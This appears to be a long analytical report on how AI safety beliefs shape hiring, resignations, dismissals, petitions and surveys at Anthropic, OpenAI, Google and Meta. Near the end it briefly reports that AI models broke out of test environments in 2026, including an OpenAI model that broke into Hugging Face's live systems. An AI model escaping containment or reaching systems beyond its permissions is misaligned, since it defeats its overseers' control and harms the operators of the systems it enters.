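The best support for the claim comes from individual cases. Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some said Amodei and Altman had also clashed personally. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, joined Anthropic in 2024 after criticising OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. But most of the 20,900 people in Zeki's data are neither founders nor safety specialists.

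The destinations of people who left DeepMind don't show whether they sorted themselves by belief. Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety, took 25 per cent, and Meta, which has no such reputation, took 21 per cent. Sorting could have produced these shares if concerned researchers chose Anthropic and unconcerned ones chose Meta, so we would need some record of what the leavers believed to tell. The DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan about the departures did not mention safety as a reason, but five people cannot represent hundreds of leavers, and a reporter asking about a talent war will hear more about pay.

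Shares are the strongest rival explanation to belief. Alphabet has been a public company since 2004, so DeepMind could not offer stock that might rise many times over on a first listing, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the reported holdings of Anthropic's staff at $232 billion. Shares explain why both younger companies drew people from DeepMind. They are a weaker explanation for moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, because OpenAI's shares were also unlisted. Still, an engineer might have preferred Anthropic because a smaller company has more room to grow.

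Momentum could also explain the pattern, since people like to join a company that others are joining. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this momentum from 2010 to 2022 in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*. They used a database of about 535 million employment records to trace moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, and identified AI jobs by keywords in titles and descriptions. The 10 per cent of firms that hired the most took 73 per cent of AI recruits in 2022, up from 56 per cent in 2010.

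They also estimated how strongly past hiring attracts more hiring. In the United States, a firm that had hired ten times as many AI workers as another could expect to hire about eleven times as many in the next period, compared with about nine times as many for other kinds of work. The advantage compounds slowly, and it may partly reflect lasting differences in how attractive the firms were. Each year about 27 per cent of the most central American firms in the AI network also dropped out of the top tenth, compared with under 10 per cent in the network for other jobs. This momentum is too weak to explain why one ratio is 22 and the other is 2. However, the study stops before the race that followed ChatGPT and counts DeepMind as part of Alphabet, so it cannot show how strongly researchers now follow one another.

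Freedom to publish explains some departures from DeepMind better than it explains arrivals at Anthropic. DeepMind's tougher publication rules became public in April 2025, and SignalFire published its 11 to 1 ratio a month later, so most of the moves behind that ratio must have happened before the rules could have upset anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep the main details of their best models secret, so a researcher who mainly wanted to publish would have done better at a university, or at Meta while it was still known for openness.

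Computing power doesn't explain the early moves well, but it may explain recent ones. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic had far less of it than Google, yet DeepMind's engineers were already leaving for Anthropic. Anthropic has since committed to spending $637 billion on computing, Fried reports, or about $120 million per employee. But much of that capacity will serve customers instead of researchers, and Google and Meta also have enormous amounts, so computing power is probably necessary to compete for staff but not decisive.

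People sometimes follow managers or colleagues to a new company, which the totals don't show. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, built a start-up of about 60 people, 20 of whom came from OpenAI, according to Nolan's 2025 article. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold, followed Jumper to Anthropic soon after he moved. Tom Hurd of Zeki describes people leaving DeepMind to start companies and "bringing some of their friends with them". If people often move in groups, a company that gains thirty researchers may have persuaded only ten leaders, and the choices of two or three leaders could explain the difference between taking 25 per cent of DeepMind's leavers and taking 21 per cent. SignalFire adds that Anthropic's employees praise its autonomy and its lack of "title politics", which could attract people whatever they think about risk.

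A single researcher may move for several of these reasons at once. Rapid hiring and valuable shares probably explain most moves, while a reputation for safety probably decides some moves between companies that are otherwise well matched.

### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 offers a test of whether people join the company for its shares. That day, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether its newly rich staff would leave. Kedrosky points out that later recruits received their shares at much higher prices than early ones, so a new recruit has less to gain than someone who joined two years ago. If shares drew people to Anthropic, its arrivals per departure should fall once staff can sell, and OpenAI, which has not yet listed, should gain by comparison. An exodus alone would be weak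 evidence, because people with tens of millions of dollars can afford to leave for any reason, including to work on AI safety elsewhere. Falling interest among new applicants would be stronger evidence.

Comparing different kinds of staff over the same months would better isolate the effect of safety. Shares, momentum and computing power should appeal about equally to a safety researcher and to an engineer who keeps the servers running. Suppose four server engineers move from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who moves back, as random choice would predict, but the ratio for safety researchers is ten to one. The extra factor of 2.5 would need an explanation that applies only to safety researchers. Anthropic's reputation could explain it, but so could a larger safety team with more openings, so an analyst would have to adjust for openings within each specialty. Zeki already classifies people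 by expertise and could attempt this comparison.

The test would be especially useful now that Anthropic has fallen out with parts of the safety community. If safety researchers had been joining for its reputation, fewer should have joined since then, while the number of server engineers joining should have changed only with the listing.

The most direct evidence would come from a survey that asked researchers about AI risk before any of them moved, then tracked where they went. Suppose 30 per cent of DeepMind's staff were concerned about AI risk, compared with 45 per cent of those who later went to Anthropic and 20 per cent of those who went to Meta. The odds model would then give Anthropic a multiplier of 1.9 for recruits from DeepMind, and Meta one of 0.6. A hundred leavers to each company would be enough to detect a gap that large. Asking people after they move is easier but much less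 reliable, because by then they have reason to justify their choice of employer and to agree with their new colleagues.

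## Who resigns over principle, and how does that change those who stay?

Some people who leave AI companies say publicly that they are leaving because they think the company is endangering others. They are too few to affect turnover figures, but the attraction-selection-attrition cycle also depends on who leaves. If the most worried people resign first, the remaining staff are less worried on average, and the next most worried become the outliers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this process evaporative cooling.

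### How evaporative cooling works

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, pointed out that a group can become more fanatical without any member's beliefs changing, if the sceptics leave first. He was trying to explain why some cults grow more fanatical after a prophecy fails. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Members who have given away their property cannot admit that it was for nothing, so they believe harder. The term "evaporative cooling" comes from a method of cooling trapped atoms, in which physicists let the fastest atoms escape. Each of these carries off more than its share of the energy, so the remaining cloud is colder. The political theorist Russell Hardin had described the same mechanism in groups earlier, without using the term.

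Suppose ten staff have scores from 1 to 10 for how concerned they are about AI, and anyone who scores more than 3 above the average resigns.

| Round | Scores of staff | Average | Resign if above | Who resigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 9 and 10 |
| 2 | 1 to 8 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 to 7 | 4 | 7 | nobody |

The person who scored 8 was content to stay at the start and never became more worried, but resigned because two colleagues had gone.

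The result depends heavily on how much disagreement people will tolerate. If staff resigned when they scored more than 4 points above the average, only the person scoring 10 would leave, and the average would fall to 5. If they resigned at more than 2 points above it, five people would leave over three rounds, and the average would fall to 3. The fall also depends on departures coming mainly from the more concerned staff. If people more than 3 points below the average left too, those scoring 1, 2, 9 and 10 would leave together, and the average would stay at 5.5. The remaining staff would be more alike, as the homogeneity hypothesis predicts, but no less concerned on average. Recruitment would also limit the fall. If the company replaced each leaver with someone who scored 5.5, the average would settle at about 4.5 instead of 4.

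Yudkowsky's evidence was anecdotal. His essay mentions a member of a flying-saucer cult who left as soon as the saucer failed to arrive, and a mailing list where a small group insulted the libertarians until most of them left and most of those who stayed stopped posting. The mailing list is the closer parallel to an office, since employees can also stop arguing without quitting.

Departures may also make the views of those who stay more extreme. Sunstein (2019), in *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization*, describes how people who talk mostly to one another end up with a more extreme version of the view they began with, and argues that this effect can grow when members who dislike the group's direction leave. Glaeser and Sunstein (2007), in *Extremism and Social Learning*, explain that the rest may not notice because people adjust too little for how unrepresentative their group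 is. In the example, the seven remaining staff no longer hear from anyone who scores above 7. If they forget that the others left, they will take their colleagues' calm as evidence that there is little to fear.

An organisation can also screen out moderates deliberately. In the formal model in *Radicalisation* (Carvalho and Sacks, 2023), a radical movement that does so shrinks at first, but then grows larger and more extreme. AI companies hire mainly for skill, so the model fits them only loosely.

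### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its customers and members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. He worried that the people who care most about quality are often both the best at complaining and the first to go, so their leaving makes the decline worse. Loyalty slows this down. The Flossbach von Storch Research Institute (2023) quotes his argument that loyal members with the most potential influence stay longer than they otherwise would, because they reasonably expect to achieve reform from within. In the worked example, loyalty would mean tolerating a gap of 4 instead of 3, which would keep two of the three leavers in the company.

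Hirschman expected voice to work best where a few buyers account for much of a firm's sales, since the firm cannot afford to lose one. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) formally models customers who complain only if they expect a response, and firms that respond to customers whose future business is valuable. The paper tests this model on tweets to major American airlines and finds that complaints rose when service got worse, especially where one airline dominated the local market.

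An employer's reasoning about a researcher is similar. It pays a company to give way when

cost of giving way < chance that the objector leaves if ignored × cost of losing the objector.

Suppose an objector has a 20 per cent chance of resigning if the company refuses a concession that would cost $10 million. If replacing that person would cost $1 million, the expected loss from refusing is $200,000, and the company does better to ignore the complaint. If losing them would cost $100 million, the expected loss is $20 million, and the company should concede, even though the objection is the same.

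The larger figure is plausible for the few people who received the enormous offers of 2025. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that their perks include favourable vesting schedules, which set when employees own their shares. Researchers who already own their shares can more credibly threaten to leave. An engineer with ordinary skills, or a junior member of a safety team, has much less leverage.

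Employees who are hard to replace have more influence when they speak up, whatever they want to achieve. OpenAI's staff showed this in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him, and he returned within days. Some of the directors who had to give way were among the company's leaders most worried about AI.

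### From the founding of Anthropic to the exits of 2024

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020, and in 2021 he and six former colleagues founded Anthropic, mainly because of concerns about safety. Amodei later argued directly for exit over voice, though his own exit made him very rich. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people one trusts and pursue one's own.

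A group that leaves together moves concern around the industry without reducing it. If the three leavers in the worked example founded their own company, its average score would be 9 and the old company's would be 4, but the average across all ten people would still be 5.5. Nobody surveyed OpenAI's staff before and after Anthropic's founders left, so the size of the shift there is unknown. OpenAI continued to do safety research after they left. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

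OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike, who then joined Anthropic, said the team had struggled to get computing power. Sutskever made no public complaint and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, had resigned in April after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. In August he told Fortune that about 16 people at OpenAI were working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, down from about 30.

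Fourteen departures would be about 1 per cent of a company of 1,500 people. Even if all fourteen were concerned and half the company was too, the concerned share would fall only from 50 to 49.5 per cent. But nearly half the specialists, whose job was to raise objections, had gone. A survey of average opinion could therefore miss the main effect of these departures.

### The resignations of 2026

On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since its formation early in 2025, announced his resignation in a letter that warned of a world "in peril". Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics", though it hinted at tensions inside the company. Sharma later wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* (posted as mrinank) that he had wanted only to say goodbye and had not expected the letter to spread so widely. The letter is weak evidence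 of what he thought the company had done wrong, although readers took it as a judgment on Anthropic.

According to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), an OpenAI researcher left the same week, citing ethical concerns. Another OpenAI employee, Hieu Pham, wrote on X that he finally felt the existential threat from AI, but he did not announce that he was leaving. OpenAI also disbanded its mission alignment team, which was meant to ensure that advanced AI benefited all of humanity. A company can weaken internal criticism by doing this, even if nobody resigns. Axios also reported that most people at these companies remained optimistic about steering the technology safely.

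Jacob Coxon's resignation in September attracted far more attention. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then, from July 2026, at Anthropic, which had a better reputation for safety. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his conclusion that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

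One person's impression of two workplaces, formed over only about two months in Anthropic's case, cannot establish that their staffs differ. But Coxon had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, and his description fits the idea that concerned researchers had been moving there from OpenAI. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Amodei then told a television interviewer that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, which Coxon disavowed almost immediately, according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), a critical essay on the forum LessWrong.

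David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, complained in October more about working habits than about the odds of extinction. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) cites an essay in The Atlantic in which Robinson wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's argument that releasing products and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it kept improving its safety measures.

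Robinson also claimed to be among OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years. Most of this is due to the company's growth, and less to people leaving. If OpenAI's technical staff had grown by 97 per cent and lost 14 per cent every year, roughly the rates for 2025, only about 6 per cent of them would have been there that long. With the same growth and no departures, the figure would be 9 per cent.

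Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and came to lead a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, updated on 1 December, Zarkesh (2026) writes that he left about three months earlier, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better. He credits the company for its alignment research and for delaying its next large training run, but argues that it has sped up the AI race. He also thinks Anthropic's case for building powerful AI gives it a reason to keep thinking badly of its rivals, since the more it trusted OpenAI, the harder it would be to defend its own acceleration.

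Zarkesh's account of why he had not seen this earlier closely resembles Glaeser and Sunstein's explanation. He writes that biases are hard to recognise among intelligent, well-meaning people who share them, and that he understood his own only after hundreds of conversations outside the company. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's report, adds that he had described Anthropic's culture as a "hive mind" while he worked there. He may have moved from one set of shared assumptions to another, since the people he talked to included employees of rival companies. But he joined Anthropic because he believed in the founders' premise, so he understood it as an insider.

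### Dismissals

A researcher who resigns over principle has decided that they disagree too much with their employer to stay, whereas in a dismissal the employer decides, often for reasons outsiders cannot check. OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner later said that the document was a harmless safety paper he had shared with outside researchers for comment, and that he had earlier angered managers by warning the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his warnings had led to his dismissal.

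On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three more staff, all working on safety or alignment. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article in the Chinese publication 爱范儿 about Robinson's resignation, quotes a statement accusing them of handling sensitive information outside the company's procedures. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until he left in July, objected that the company had not revealed what kind of information was involved. He accepted that safety researchers should not be free to disclose technical secrets, but thought the type of information determined whether such a severe step was justified. Robinson's resignation became public two days later, but no report has connected it to the dismissals.

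These dismissals are not reliable evidence of the three researchers' views, and they should not count as resignations over principle. They could still affect the people who remain. If staff believe that the three mishandled secrets, they will be more careful with documents. If they suspect that OpenAI was punishing criticism, some will stop criticising, and the company will seem calmer even though nobody has changed their mind. Yudkowsky advised groups to wait until well after an expulsion seems justified before expelling anyone, because removing one outlier makes someone else the oddest person left. Employers are less free to wait when the alleged offence involves confidential information, particularly if they think it could happen again.

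### Have those who stayed become less concerned?

In 2026, the staff who remained after these exits seem to have become more outspoken and more worried, which is the opposite of what strong cooling would produce. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, also backed Coxon, and wrote of AI developers in general that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

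If Marks is right, attrition has not stripped the senior ranks of concerned people. But senior staff often joined early, and Anthropic's early recruits came largely from the AI safety community, so the pattern could reflect who joined in 2021 rather than who stayed. Marks was also generalising from the people he knows, and as a safety researcher he probably knows an unusually worried group.

OpenAI lost many of its safety specialists in 2024, so its staff are a better test of how departures change those who stay. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that favours AI development, after some researchers openly criticised the group. Researchers and other employees also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI has since supported a transparency bill in Illinois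 and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California.

OpenAI attributes its policy to what it sees in its own technology. People close to the companies told Curi that executives were also adapting to a political backlash and trying to shape rules they now expected anyway. Both explanations are plausible, and the researchers who claim to have influenced the policy have reason to exaggerate. Better evidence comes from a source close to the Trump administration, who had no wish to praise the researchers but complained to Curi that they had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. The source may have wanted to embarrass the company, but the complaint would make little sense if OpenAI's researchers had stopped speaking up.

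Employees of different AI companies have also spoken up together without resigning. In February 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. The letter, as quoted by the software developer Reece (2026), was meant to stop the government from dividing the companies by making each fear that another would give in. By July more than 1,300 employees had signed a petition for tools to slow AI development.

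The earlier departures may still have reduced concern among those who stayed. During 2026 AI models broke out of test environments and into real companies' systems, which would alarm researchers whether or not their most worried colleagues had left. OpenAI's staff might have been even more concerned if the people who left in 2024 had stayed. Hiring also complicates the comparison, because most of the company's current staff joined after those exits. And some concerned people have come back. Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI before leaving in 2021, joined its board and safety committee in the same week that Coxon resigned, and warned that most people could die if companies built superintelligence without better alignment. A director has more influence over a company than many researchers do, although one appointment barely changes the average opinion of its staff.

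Departures from Anthropic may be leaving behind a staff more convinced that the company is right to take part in the AI race, but no less worried about the dangers of AI. Coxon and Zarkesh differed from their colleagues mainly in no longer believing that Anthropic's participation was justified. Colleagues who endorsed Coxon's fears kept working there. If people with doubts about participating keep leaving, their departures will add to the effect of the refusals to join, and a survey covering only the risk of catastrophe would show no change.

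### Why famous exits are a poor sample

Resignations that reach the news overrepresent people who leave because of AI risk. Engineers who leave for better pay, or because they think the company has become too cautious, have little reason to explain their departure publicly. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, 200 of them concerned about AI risk, and a tenth of each group leaves in a year. Twenty concerned people and eighty others go, so 20 per cent of the remaining staff are still concerned. If five of the twenty publish letters and none of the eighty do, readers will hear of five departures, all over safety, and may conclude that the share of concerned staff is falling.

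At OpenAI's 2025 departure rate, about 140 of every 1,000 technical staff would leave in a year, but only a handful of people have publicly resigned over principle in 2026. Even senior departures can be hard to classify, because people who work on safety may leave for other reasons. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, reported in July that one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives would leave that month, after several former employees had moved to Anthropic.

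The sample of leavers who speak publicly has also changed over time. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused, as Kokotajlo did, risked losing shares they had already earned. After reporters revealed the terms, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. Public criticism would therefore probably have increased after that date even if leavers were no unhappier than before.

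Money now makes it easier to speak out. 爱范儿 reports that sceptics want anyone resigning over conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold, because, they say, people seem to find their moral compass once they no longer need to work. Wealth does not make a warning false, and Zarkesh left before Anthropic's shares were listed. But wealth affects who can afford to give a warning, so Anthropic's listing may make public resignations more common there even if nobody's opinion of the company changes.

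## Do staff at different companies, and outside them, think differently?

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that the leading companies might be close to automating their own research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing that progress. The signatories are listed with their employers, so the list is the best public evidence on whether staff at different labs hold different views.

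The GitHub user akrolsmir saved the list that day. This copy, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The other 18 worked at companies such as Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic supplied nearly half the signatures, but the counts mean little without adjusting for company size, since Google has about 35 times as many staff as Anthropic.

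### Signatures per employee

The best guide to Anthropic's headcount is Fried's report that the company had $6.6 million of revenue per employee in the twelve months to September 2026. Revenue for that period was about $36 billion, made up of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026), $17 billion in the third quarter, according to a later filing, and perhaps $2 billion or $3 billion in the last quarter of 2025. That implies roughly 5,400 employees. If that headcount dates from September, and the whole company was growing as fast as its research staff, about 4,600 people worked there when the petition appeared.

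OpenAI has no comparable filing. It had about 1,500 staff in mid-2024. If the whole company then grew by 97 per cent a year, as its technical staff did in 2025, it would have had about 5,800 by July 2026. Google's parent employs about 190,000 people, and Meta roughly 70,000.

| Company | Signatories | Estimated staff | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 4,600 to 5,400 | 10 to 12% |
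| OpenAI | 330 | 5,800 | 6% |
| Google | 191 | 190,000 | 0.1% |
| Meta | 62 | 70,000 | 0.1% |

So about one in nine Anthropic employees and one in seventeen OpenAI employees signed. Other estimates are much higher. An article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), put Anthropic's rate at almost one in four, which would be right only if the company had about 2,100 staff.

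Only the keenest people sign petitions, so a small difference in average opinion can produce a two-to-one difference in signing. If willingness to sign follows a bell curve with the same spread at both companies, and everyone above the same threshold signs, then the average Anthropic employee is about a third of a standard deviation more willing than the average OpenAI employee, and between 2 and 3 per cent of the variance in willingness lies between the two companies. That is close to the 3 per cent of variance in party allegiance that lies between American workplaces in the same place, industry and occupation. The estimate is sensitive to OpenAI's headcount, and would be less than 1 per cent if OpenAI had 4,000 staff and about 6 per cent if it had 8,000.

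### What a signature measures

The rates fall in roughly the same order as the employers' support for the petition. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei signed it and that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. Google's official account did not comment, according to Huxiu, although Hassabis had proposed an American-led international body two weeks earlier. Mark Zuckerberg argued in the Wall Street Journal the same day that the really dangerous idea was that only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe.

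Anthropic employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their chief executive, while Meta employees who signed were contradicting theirs. Signing rates would have differed even if staff at the two companies were equally concerned. The signatures from Meta are thus stronger evidence of concern, particularly that of its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta had hired from OpenAI. He wrote that AI was progressing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for".

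The official endorsements probably persuaded few people by themselves, since the website of *Pacing the Frontier* later counted 1,171 signatories, only 37 more than on the first day. But the letter had been circulating privately, and Anthropic's staff may well have known that their chief executive and several co-founders had signed it. The number of signatures from each company would also have depended on how widely people shared the draft there, whatever the staff thought.

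About a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, withheld their names. The organisers checked everyone's employment through a company email address or other proof, such as a photograph of a staff badge. Outsiders can be fairly confident that the anonymous signatories are real, but can't tell what jobs they do. Anonymity presumably raised the count most at companies where signing was awkward. It would not have reassured anyone who distrusted the organisers or worried that an employer might notice the verification email.

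The named signatories include people who do no research, among them a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic and a content producer at Meta. Total headcount is therefore the right denominator for Anthropic and OpenAI, but Google's headcount includes a huge number of people who have nothing to do with AI models. If Google DeepMind had 6,000 staff and all 191 of Google's signatories worked there, its rate would be 3 per cent. That is an upper limit for a unit of that size, because the list includes a security executive from Google's cloud business and software engineers who may work anywhere in the company. Similarly, Meta's rate would be at most 2 per cent if its AI division had 3,000 people. Even on these most generous assumptions, the rates at Google and Meta are lower than OpenAI's, but by a factor of two or three instead of sixty.

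Events may have affected the companies unequally too. A week before the petition, an OpenAI model had escaped from a test environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Huxiu quotes Altman as calling it the first safety incident he had felt physically. Fewer OpenAI staff might have signed if the incident hadn't happened.

Some critics thought the motives were commercial. Huxiu cites a commenter on the forum Hacker News who asked whether the leading companies wanted to change the rules because Chinese models with freely available weights were catching up. Employees who own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI could gain from rules that held back cheaper rivals but lose heavily if governments slowed the whole industry, so self-interest does not clearly predict which way they would lean.

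The statement is also mild enough for people with different views to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the world was "locked in a deadly race", whereas John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed because it would help create common knowledge about a possible need for coordination. Jacob Coxon signed too, two months before he resigned from Anthropic. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down at once, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out pacing the frontier unilaterally. At the time, an Anthropic salesperson could sign without expecting the company to sell less, although Amodei announced a delay to its next large training run in November.

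The nine in ten who did not sign may still be concerned. Some will never have seen the letter, and others may have thought it too weak or disliked relying on the American government. A petition counts people who agree strongly enough to act, so it is a poor guide to what most staff think.

### Where staff put their money

Donations cost more than signatures, and American law requires campaigns to disclose larger donations along with the donor's employer. In June 2026 Alex Bores, who supported the right of states to pass AI safety laws, ran in a Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed him. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that the OpenAI employees who donated most gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and to groups that backed him. Anthropic's staff gave in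 line with their own leaders.

On this issue, OpenAI's big donors were closer to their competitors than to their president. That fits the petition, which OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer signed alongside Amodei. It also goes against the simplest prediction from the attraction-selection-attrition cycle, that a company's staff will come to share its leaders' outlook. In Van den Steen's later model, more important employees should share beliefs more strongly, but here the disagreement was among OpenAI's most senior people.

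It is unclear how far the split extends below the top donors. Federal law limits a person's gift to a candidate to $3,500 per election, so a hundred employees, less than 2 per cent of OpenAI's staff, would have produced $350,000 by giving the maximum for the primary. A handful of rich researchers could have produced the same total by writing large cheques to outside groups, which have no such limit. Donors were also more sorted by party than other workers in the American data.

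Donations may also exaggerate the opposition to Brockman. He had already given heavily to a political group that favours AI development, so employees who agreed with him had little reason to add a few thousand dollars, while those who disagreed had to donate to counter him. Anthropic staff who agreed with Amodei could likewise have left the spending to him and the company. Some gave anyway, which suggests commitment, but colleagues who disagreed may have kept their money out of public records.

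### Lab staff and academics in interviews

The comparisons so far cover only AI company staff. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed researchers at AI companies and in academia to find out whether the two groups think differently. The interviews, held in August and September 2025, covered whether AI would come to automate AI research, which dangers would follow and what governments should do. They lasted 40 to 60 minutes each, and participants remained anonymous.

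The team invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, and nine were academics, including five PhD students. The rest came from other companies and non-profits. The team found seven participants through their publications on subjects such as recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself) and eight through conference workshops, several of them on related topics. The other ten came through personal recommendations, including connections from the MATS fellowship in AI safety. The academics had therefore already thought about the subject more than most of their colleagues.

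Most lab researchers saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement of existing systems. The academics were divided, and several saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Some academics also showed little concern about the risks. Yet 20 of the 25 participants named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent dangers from AI, so the main disagreement was over how likely it was to happen soon. Participants were split over whether governments should set fixed limits on capabilities, but almost all favoured more transparency.

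The comparison is very small, with only seven lab researchers and nine academics. Suppose that all seven lab researchers had seen a clear path and only four of the academics had. If the two groups held the same views, chance would produce a split that lopsided about one time in thirty. That would be suggestive, but a few changes in how the interviewers classified ambiguous answers could undo it. Claude, Anthropic's model, sorted the transcripts into the categories used in the comparison, and nobody measured whether a second human reader would agree with the themes Field drew from them.

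The way participants were recruited could skew the comparison in either direction. Academics who study self-improving AI probably take it more seriously than other academics, so the gap between labs and universities as a whole could be wider than the one measured. Lab researchers recruited through a safety fellowship may discuss these scenarios more than the average lab engineer, which would make the labs look more convinced than they are.

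Social pressure could also affect what people say. A lab researcher described such conversations as encouraged from the top, while in a university "you can't talk about this" for fear of losing funding. One PhD student said that academics who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors, risked looking like crackpots. If these descriptions are accurate, some academics hide their belief and some lab staff hide their doubt, so the two groups differ less in private opinion than in what they will say to colleagues. Anonymous interviews should reduce this effect, though people can keep talking the same way out of habit.

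Geography is another possible explanation. Participants who knew European or Chinese research communities described widespread scepticism there, and one contrasted it with Silicon Valley. Since the frontier labs cluster around San Francisco, some of the apparent difference between companies and universities may be a difference between California and everywhere else. This comparison doesn't show whether people bring their views to the labs or pick them up there.

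The interviews are also more than a year old. At the time, some participants expected AI to progress from coding tasks that take a skilled person an hour or two to projects that take forty hours. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that public models could complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, succeeding half the time. Some of the doubtful academics may have changed their minds since.

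The interviews cannot show whether Anthropic's researchers differ from Meta's, because Field and colleagues grouped participants by type of employer. Naming the company might have identified the person. The petition does name signers' companies, but it records only one opinion, and only from people who held it.

### Surveys of the wider field

Surveys cover more people in less depth. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience of machine learning and got 111 responses. Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Of the respondents who gave their occupation, two thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

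Academics averaged 3.27 on whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, compared with 3.57 for people in industry and 1.57 for safety researchers. The gap between academics and industry was about a quarter of a standard deviation, smaller than the margin of error, but safety researchers were nearly one and a half standard deviations below academics. The pattern was much the same on whether people can always just switch off a misbehaving AI, with averages of 2.93 for academics, 2.71 for people in industry and 1.29 for safety researchers.

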